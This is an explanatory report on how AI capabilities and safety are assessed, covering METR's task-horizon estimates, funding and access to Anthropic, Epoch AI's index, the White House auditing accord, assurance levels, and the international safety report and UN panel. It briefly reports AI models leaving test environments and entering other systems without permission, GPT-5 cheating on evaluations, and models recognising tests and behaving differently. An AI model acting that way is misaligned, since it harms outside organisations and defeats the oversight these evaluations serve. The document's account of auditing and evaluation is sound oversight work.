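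Models soon outgrew this set too. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that people should not take the specific number literally. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR therefore added longer tasks and published its results on November 20. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

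A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months doubles about 3.3 times a year, which is a tenfold increase. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would grow a little more than threefold in a year.

The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Reaching 27 hours 20 months later took about 4.75 doublings, an average of about 4.2 months per doubling. That is slower than 3.6 months, which could mean that progress sped up, but the comparison is too rough to show this because METR used different tasks for the two measurements. If the March 2025 model would have managed only half an hour on the new tasks, the average would be 3.5 months per doubling, and if it would have managed two hours, the average would be 5.3 months.

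METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

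They also warn that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Timing one person on a 27-hour task takes more than three working days, and METR needs several people to get a reliable average. Tasks that call for judgement need human graders, who may disagree.

### Errors in the estimates

The estimates are weakest for long tasks. In the January 2026 set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the others.

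In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual horizons were much less certain. METR ignores people's failed attempts, so if only the fastest people finish a task, its recorded time is too short. Accounting for these failures raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon would become about 28 hours or five.

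Kwa and colleagues had already said that they trusted the trend more than any single horizon. If a task set contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon goes up and the doubling time hardly changes. But ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had stronger people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and affect the trend.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, found a different problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30. Outside that range, it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to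 five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that nobody has a true scale of AI capability. Each degree on a thermometer is the same increase in temperature, but going from a one-hour horizon to two hours may not be the same improvement as going from ten hours to 20. Exponential growth in horizons therefore doesn't establish that capability is growing exponentially. This matters less to someone who only wants to know which tasks AI can do.

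### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a clear standard of success. Most jobs involve other people, unstated goals and results that a computer can't score. OpenAI reported a 46% success rate for its agents on research tasks of two to four hours, which suggests a horizon of roughly three hours on the company's internal work, about a ninth of METR's figure of 27 hours.

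Kwa and colleagues offer one possible reason for such a gap. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. OpenAI's estimates may instead assume someone who already knows the project.

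In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a much larger gap for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Naam's horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam calculated these horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

METR's main reply to such criticism is that the trend holds even where the measured level is wrong. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate to less messy ones. METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting points. If the trend also holds for real work, even a tenfold error in the level would shift forecasts by only about 12 months,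 at 3.6 months per doubling.

Naam disputes this too, reporting that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continued, the chart would be a poor guide to when AI could take over real research. But four months is a short period, and the tasks may have become harder.

People's own reports are not enough to establish how much AI helps them. In *Why donate?*, METR reports that it ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers and found that they systematically overestimated the benefit.

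### Who pays METR

METR relies mainly on donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED, and other donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. AISI also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, but they let it use their models extensively for free.

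METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though its rule used to be looser. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once posted that METR was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

The stricter rule removes one conflict, but METR still depends on companies for access to anything they have not released. It also recruits from the same small group of specialists as the companies. Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI in 2025, now works at METR, and one of Kwa's co-authors has moved to Anthropic.

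### What companies let METR see and publish

METR needs little from a developer to measure the time horizon of a public model. Its policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the result. METR doesn't have the staff to test every model, so a model's absence from the chart is not evidence that the model is weak.

Judging whether a model is dangerous takes more access. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used another AI system to review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not doing badly on purpose, and also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

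Anthropic went much further in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine.

Five days later, METR published a review that it had begun under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's feedback without altering its conclusions. A veto still makes favourable reviews harder to trust in general, because the public may never hear of reviews that a company blocked.

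On November 5 METR published two reviews based on the deeper access. This time Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. One review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, including training data on computing power, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

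Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't judge whether it supports the conclusion.

The terms did let METR disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

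Six weeks before these reviews, Cotra argued in a personal capacity that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Scientists have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so experts can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Publishing the evidence lets other scientists form their own view and makes it easier to spot an evaluator who is too friendly to the company.

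The redacted assessment fell well short of that ideal. But if the missing evidence would speed up rival developers, publishing it could increase the risk that worries METR. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, and suggests that Congress obtain the full version. Legislators could then check METR's reasoning without giving the details to competitors.

### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

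Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the list of notable models, can avoid most of these negotiations because its Capabilities Index uses test scores, many of them public, and needs no confidential company records. The index combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. A single benchmark can't cover both weak and strong models for long, because weak models score close to zero on a hard test and strong ones get almost everything right on an easy one. But many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, so Epoch AI can estimate the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together, much as an examiner might compare students who took different exams with some questions in common.

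The index covers a wider range of skills than METR's software tasks, but its points have no everyday meaning. A legislator can at least relate an eight-hour horizon to a day's work, but can't tell from a five-point rise in the index what a model can newly do. Epoch AI also republishes METR's horizons.

Epoch AI is less strict than METR about taking money from AI companies. It gets most of its funding from grants and donations, but it also has contracts with government bodies and AI companies, including Google. It worked with OpenAI to create a mathematics benchmark.

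Epoch AI has also tested whether a high score on its index means that a model can do a real job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Other organisations could run the same kind of test on their own work, using models already on sale.

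## External auditors under the White House accord

METR was able to review Anthropic and publish the results because Anthropic invited it in and let it publish. In September 2026, Anthropic and five other American companies made a less specific promise to have an outside auditor or evaluator check their safety controls. How much outsiders will learn depends on who hires the auditors, what they can see and who reads their reports, most of which the companies have not yet settled.

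### What the six companies agreed

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. The accord gave no dates for them, but the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force on December 3:

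| Layer | What each company promised | Dates agreed on December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal checks | Have a team confirm that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by December 31 |
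| External audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31 |
| Board review | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from all of these people and make sure problems get fixed | Aim to meet by January 31 |

The promise about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed similar failures.

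The accord has no legal force. The White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Some of its deadlines are also not firm. The companies only "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could keep its promise by signing a contract in December for an audit that ends in 2028.

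### Who chooses the auditor and who reads the report

In practice, each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The accord names no auditors (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026).

The accord also sets no standard for how well a control must work to pass the auditors' assessment. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and they have until January 31 to put minimum standards in place. They must hire their auditors a month earlier, so a company may agree the terms of an audit before it has settled the standards the auditor will apply. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. For example, a company could promise to monitor its public chatbot and ask the auditor to confirm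 that it does. The auditor could truthfully do so even if the company's staff used a stronger, unreleased model with no monitoring.

The auditors report to the board committee, and Mascellino's account of the accord mentions no duty to publish. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended when he spoke at the White House. An audit report that only directors read will do little to build that confidence.

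The federal government has also been secretive about its own reviews of frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump three weeks before the accord, asked the administration to publish the voluntary framework behind its June executive order.

### The four assurance levels

Eight months before the accord, Brundage and colleagues published a detailed plan for auditing frontier AI companies. Under the plan, auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead readers about the company. The flagship chatbot may have good safeguards while a version made for one large customer has none. A company may also protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, and a thief who copied the weights could run them without any safeguards.

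Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can see how much an auditor checked and how much it took on trust.

At AAL-1, the auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one AI system. The auditor has black-box access to several versions of the model, can read the chain of thought and can switch filters on and off. The company also provides written statements, an organisation chart and interviews with a few key staff. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, or glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor would typically conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor largely takes the company's word for everything else, so it would miss deliberate concealment.

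An AAL-2 audit takes months, and the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. The auditor gets grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of the company's computing use, and the company's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). It repeats some of the company's tests to see whether staff ran them as described, and checks that the model it examines is the one customers use. It could then report that it had reproduced the company's results and that the company had followed its own rules for releasing the model. An auditor at this level can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but a company determined to hide a training run could probably still do so.

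Auditors at AAL-3 stay for years. They have white-box access to all the company's models, can see the training data and internal messages about safety, and may examine any system or decision. They watch major training runs and releases as they happen. With reliable records of computing power, they could say that the company had carried out no secret training run above an agreed size. Tampering with the monitoring equipment or collusion among several parties could still fool them.

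AAL-4 is meant to convince even someone who assumes the company will cheat whenever it can. Its methods come partly from arms control. Several audit teams with no ties to one another inspect sites without warning, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. Special hardware and cryptographic records show what the company's machines have been doing. Brundage and colleagues think countries such as the United States and China might need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety. Even these auditors could miss a completely new method of evasion.

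The paper estimates, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year, which is still small beside the cost of developing a leading model. The main obstacle to the higher levels is that the technology for them isn't ready. In January 2026 the paper said AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

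Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already do this kind of assessment, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. This is a reason to be cautious about their optimistic timetable, though it doesn't undermine the distinctions between the levels. The accord requires no particular level, so a company could satisfy it with something weaker than AAL-1.

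### One claim at the lowest and highest levels

Suppose a company claims that its safeguards stop its model from helping anyone make a biological weapon.

An AAL-1 auditor might write 300 forbidden requests and find that the company's filter blocks every one. A filter that missed 1% of such requests would have only about a 5% chance of blocking all 300, so the auditor could say with some confidence that this one misses fewer than 1%. The auditor should also try the requests with the filter off. If the model refuses them anyway, the auditor has learned little about what the filter adds.

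This conclusion covers only requests like the 300 that the auditor wrote. A real attacker keeps rewording a request until something works, and may find a trick that gets past the filter nearly every time. The auditor would also have to admit that it tested the version the company supplied and trusted the company to give customers the same one.

An AAL-4 auditor could check what the AAL-1 auditor has to assume. Tamper-evident records would show whether every copy of the model ran behind the filter, and inspectors could look for machines missing from the records. Separate teams would attack both the filter and the monitoring. The auditor could then say that the safeguards were in place wherever the model ran, even if the company had been trying to deceive it.

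Even an AAL-4 audit couldn't guarantee that nobody would ever get past the safeguards. A high assurance level means that the auditor's conclusion is very likely to be correct, and that conclusion may be that the safeguards are weak. AISI's testers have broken the safeguards of every system they examined for its Trends Report. An honest AAL-4 report would therefore probably give the time skilled attackers needed to get through and leave readers to judge whether that was long enough.

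### The access auditors have gained since 2024

Casper and colleagues argued against black-box audits in 2024, when outside auditors mostly had to work through the same kind of interface as customers. They said that testers who see only outputs learn which inputs cause a failure but not why, so they can't tell how far the problem extends. Testers can't rely on the model's explanation of its answer, because it may not reflect how the model reached that answer. They also often can't study a system's parts separately, so a good filter may hide a dangerous model. Black-box testers also give developers little help in fixing the problems they find.

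Besides white-box access, Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results. They expected companies to worry about leaks and suggested technical, physical and legal protections.

Access had improved only slightly by December 2025, when Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still had only black-box access. Some government institutes had seen chains of thought and internal documents, but white-box access remained rare. Anthropic and AISI had helped test a secure computing system that lets an evaluator examine a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. So far it had run only on small models not in commercial use.

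METR has gone further than most outside auditors. Brundage and colleagues count its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's November 2026 reviews drew on staff interviews and internal test results, which are part of what an AAL-2 auditor needs. At least one developer has therefore accepted giving an outsider this access. The other signatories have not said whether their auditors will get as much access.

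### The problem of the paying client

The best-known warnings about auditors who depend on a client's fees come from accounting. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, which earned large fees from the company, had approved misleading accounts.

Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's fee should never depend on its findings, but they don't think this rule is enough, because an auditor on a fixed fee may still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again. They also want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit, and auditors to keep consulting work strictly separate from audits. They recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditing firms and AI companies.

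Brundage and colleagues would also limit how much of its income an auditor gets from any one client, though they accept that the limit may need to be higher for frontier AI. Other industries often treat 10% or 15% as the point at which a client becomes too important, but staying below that would be difficult in AI because there are so few large developers. An auditing firm that worked only for the accord's six signatories, and charged them equally, would get about 17% of its income from each. A firm with many clients in other industries could stay below the usual limit, but it might have less expertise in AI.

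Another answer is to have someone else pay. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, large customers, funds run by regulators and levies on the industry. An insurer loses money if an auditor overlooks a risk, so it has a reason to want an accurate report. But some insurers refuse to cover harm from AI, and an insurer has less reason to care about a disaster so large that its policy would cover only a fraction of the damage.

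A field experiment in Gujarat, India, gives some reason to think that it matters who pays the auditor. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a system in which auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the new source of payment. A pollution reading is also much easier to check than a judgement about an AI model.

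Brundage and colleagues didn't choose between these options but wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The six companies are due to hire their own auditors by the same date.

Donations, which METR relies on, would avoid the payment problem, but donors may not want to pay for yearly audits of some of the world's richest companies.

### Criticism from professional auditors

Some of the accord's sharpest critics sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who may do an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Companies could keep their promise with either a thorough audit or a superficial one. An audit firm might even judge controls it had helped design. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, public methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on audit quality.

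Her company, Schellman, offers accredited AI assurance, and strict qualifications would keep out some of its competitors. Patrick Sullivan of the auditing firm A-LIGN is just as open about his position in the title of his Federal News Network article, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors, who could otherwise be undercut by others.

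They may be right despite their commercial interest, because if customers can't tell a good audit from a bad one, the cheapest and most lenient auditor will tend to win the work. But rules written by established firms could favour the skills those firms already have. Brundage and colleagues observe that ordinary security audits are a mature business, whereas methods for checking AI-specific dangers are far less developed. A firm may be excellent at checking whether a company follows its procedures and still be unable to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. Desai acknowledges part of this, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals both have necessary skills but that neither group is automatically qualified to judge a whole system.

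Zuckerberg gave the companies' main defence at the signing, when he told reporters "this is a start". The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. There is also a reasonable case for not fixing every rule now. Brundage and colleagues warn that setting standards too early could lock in immature methods, and that very strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude many of the few people with the right expertise because they own shares in AI companies.

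The limits of current science don't explain why the accord omits basic disclosures. A company could already name its auditor, state the fee and list any other business between them.

Trump defended self-policing on different grounds, telling reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. Brundage and colleagues share some of his doubts about governments, which struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology. They conclude that private auditors should carry out most audits under public supervision. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, would accredit AI auditors and could remove those who did poor work.

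### What the law requires of outside assessors

Europe and New York have written rules on outside assessment, but most of them ask for less than a full audit:

| Rule | Is outside assessment required? | Who chooses the assessor? | Who gets the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Promised, but not legally required | The company | A committee of its board |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes for companies that sign, with exceptions | The company | The EU's AI Office, with public summaries where needed |
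| New York's RAISE Act | No, but developers must disclose how they use outside assessors | The company | The public, through the company's own account |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, every year for the largest online platforms and search engines | The company | Regulators and the public |

The EU code covers models that could pose very large-scale risks. A company that signs it agrees to have qualified outsiders evaluate such a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has looked for evaluators and found none. Brundage and colleagues think the second exception could matter, because there are still few qualified evaluators. Signatories must also let outsiders study models after release. Signing is voluntary but makes it easier to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Meta has refused to sign.

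The Act itself requires developers of these models to test them, but not to bring in outsiders. It does allow the European Commission to evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do the work, in which case the regulator rather than the developer chooses the assessor.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have required an annual independent audit, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The law takes effect in January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it makes large developers explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer that uses none can say so and still comply.

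The Digital Services Act sets detailed rules for audits, though it is not mainly about AI models. The company pays for the audit, but the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The company must publish the audit report, though it can remove confidential material. The White House accord also lets companies pay their own auditors, but it includes none of these protections.

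### Reports for boards and reports for the public

Directors and the public need different things from an audit. A board committee needs the details, such as which filter failed and who ignored the warning, because it has to get the problem fixed. Publishing all of that could help attackers. Staff may also answer an auditor more frankly if their words won't be published.

But directors answer mainly to shareholders, and the people at risk from an AI system may have no connection with the company. A committee could decide that a delay would cost too much and release a model despite the auditor's doubts, and nobody outside the company would know about them. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so directors would be in a weak position to overrule him.

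Financial auditors publish a short opinion on a company's accounts and give the board's audit committee a more detailed report in private. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI. The published report would state what the auditor examined, what it left out and why, the assurance level, the conclusions and any reservations. If the company refused to provide something important without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company in its findings. A public website could list each company's auditor and latest results, and mark a result as out of date once the company had changed its systems.

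A company that discloses only that it was audited may leave the public worse informed than before. Customers may take "independently audited" to mean that the product is safe, even if the auditor looked at one model for three weeks or reported serious problems to the board.

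## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

An audit covers one company, but a minister setting AI policy needs to know what the published research shows as a whole and where experts disagree. Two international groups, the one that produces the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, now write evidence syntheses for this purpose. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Neither group tests models or has a right to see a company's records.

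### The report that began at Bletchley

The nations at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where Britain set up AISI, asked for a shared review of the science. Bengio's team published an interim version of the resulting International AI Safety Report in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second on February 3, 2026. AISI provides the report's secretariat.

Bengio and a group of writers draft the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of its advisory panel. The independent experts had full discretion over the content, so governments couldn't remove sentences they disliked. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

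The International AI Safety Report can't rely only on peer-reviewed articles, because much AI research comes out as preprints and companies publish their own results in system cards and blog posts. The first edition used other signs of quality, such as whether a study described its methods clearly, discussed objections in good faith and stated its limits, so a developer's own document can count as evidence.

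A yearly report soon goes out of date in this field, so the team published two shorter Key Updates between the editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, in November, covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk.

### Forty experts from 37 countries

An advisory body that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, convened in 2023 proposed the UN panel. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus on August 26, 2025, in resolution 79/325. The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where all member states can discuss policy and where the panel presents its annual report.

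More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Guterres recommended 40 of them, weighing their expertise, field, region and gender as well as governments' nominations. No country can have more than two members. The United States, China and Germany each have two, and scientists from Russia, Israel and Iran also serve. The other co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

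The consensus broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. American diplomats argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate. The panel's two American members can still serve because members sit in a personal capacity. Their terms run until February 2029, according to Minkara (2026).

Members promise not to take instructions from any government, and they must disclose potential conflicts of interest. UN staff support the panel but don't review or approve its findings. Governments argued over how independent the panel should be, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. That bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the panel works, while richer countries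 fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

Most governments agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies. Yet Oweke points out that four of its 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States. These members probably know more than most academics about how companies build AI, but they may hesitate to sign a finding that hurts their employer, even if they have disclosed the conflict of interest.

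The panel also depends on donors. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund supported its first report with money or services. None of these donors is an AI company, but there are so few that the panel could struggle if one or two stopped contributing.

The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI, so its report leaves out autonomous weapons and chemical or biological misuse involving armed forces. The line between military and non-military uses is awkward to draw, because a model that can find flaws in a hospital's network can also find them in an enemy's. Governments most interested in AI's cyber skills will need other sources on military uses.

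The panel worked fast. Its members first met on March 3, 2026, and published their preliminary report on July 1, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Ressa told reporters at the United Nations that they had written it in about a month and a half. The United Nations says the first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

### The evidence dilemma

Both groups warn governments of an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may get it too late to prevent serious harm.

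Bengio told reporters, for example, that studies of how AI affects employment take one or two years, during which AI keeps improving. Suppose a study takes two years and the time horizon of AI models (the length of task they complete half the time) doubles every seven months. The horizon will be about 11 times as long when the study ends as when it began. If it doubles every four months, it will be 64 times as long. Even a well-done study may therefore describe tools that hardly anyone still uses.

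A government facing this dilemma still has to judge which mistake is worse. Acting early does little damage if the government can easily repeal the rule, but waiting is more dangerous if the harm would be permanent, and the panel points out that some mistakes with AI may not be reversible. People can also misuse the argument, since anyone who wants a particular rule can claim that the evidence for it will arrive later.

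Bengio advises looking for decisions that will hold up in any plausible future, whether AI stops improving next month or speeds up. Paying for independent research probably meets this test. If progress stalls, governments will still want to know how existing models affect workers and children, and if it speeds up, they will need the findings sooner.

### How quickly the July figures aged

The panel's report, whose figures run through May 2026, shows how long the delay can be. It cited a finding that time horizons on certain software tasks were doubling every four to seven months, whereas METR's November 20 estimate was 3.6 months.

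To see what difference this makes, imagine that the best model had a horizon of ten hours when the panel's figures ended:

| Doubling time | Horizon after six months | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months (the slow end of the panel's range) | 18 hours | 33 hours |
| Four months (the fast end of the panel's range) | 28 hours | 80 hours |
| 3.6 months (METR's November estimate) | 32 hours | 101 hours |

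If METR's estimate of 32 hours is right, a minister who still believed in November that the best models could manage ten-hour tasks would have been wrong by a factor of about three. One who had updated the number using the fast end of the panel's range of growth rates would have arrived at 28 hours, so the trend was a much better guide than the original figure. The width of the range was a bigger problem, because after a year it allows for anything between 33 and 80 hours, and a government might plan quite differently for the two.

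The panel wrote that if the trend continued, agents would "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. Less than five months later, METR reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on its new tasks, or more than three working days.

The panel's examples from mathematics became outdated even faster. One was the rise in the best score on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark, from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. In September, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised fourth tier, the hardest, and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated. The panel also mentioned that AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In November 2026 the mathematician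 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes.

The panel had warned that any snapshot of the field would need revising, and Ressa said at the launch that May already felt like a while ago. For a government that needs a current number, METR and Epoch AI are better sources, because they update theirs as new models come out. Evidence syntheses are more useful for questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether a high score on a safety test means that a model is safe. The panel's scores have dated faster than what it said about interpreting them. It explained that a model may have memorised the answers to a test, or may recognise the test and behave differently, and both remain problems for testers.

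### What reviewers of public research can't see

In a section on information asymmetry in its preliminary report, the United Nations panel says that companies largely design the methods for testing the safety of their own models, and that the law makes them disclose only some of what they know. Beyond what the law requires, government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess against a common standard. It concludes that the public largely has to rely on the goodwill of AI developers.

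This description fits most governments better than Britain's, which has AISI to run its own tests. The panel adds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. They might not be able to use better access if they had it.

The International AI Safety Report contains similar warnings, but the two groups did not reach them independently. The UN panel cites the earlier report as its source for both the evidence dilemma and the point about developers' goodwill, and Bengio helped lead both the report and the panel. He is a prominent voice on the dangers of AI and co-president of LawZero, an organisation that works on safer AI systems. The 39 other members of the UN panel could have rejected these points, so their agreement still adds some support.

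The panel has much the same problem as the government experts it describes. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research, and it can't demand a company's documents. Its sources on Claude Mythos Preview included two Anthropic publications and an account by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had used the model to find flaws in its own software. To describe how much AI contributes to AI development, the panel could write only that developers "reportedly" generate 75% of their new code with AI.

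Reviewing more studies doesn't solve this problem, because reviewers can't count the failed tests that companies leave unpublished.

As a remedy, Ressa proposed at the press conference that official statisticians and independent evaluators have access to data on how people use AI, with privacy protections. They could then measure AI's effects on the economy, which economists currently forecast to be anywhere from small to ten times that size. The panel could review their findings without seeing the confidential data.

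### What 40 people can agree on

Ressa called the preliminary report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that 40 scientists from different backgrounds move towards the centre when they have to agree, and that the most disputed findings need the most evidence and negotiation. Their agreement also makes it harder for a government to dismiss a warning as American or Chinese propaganda, because scientists from both countries have approved it.

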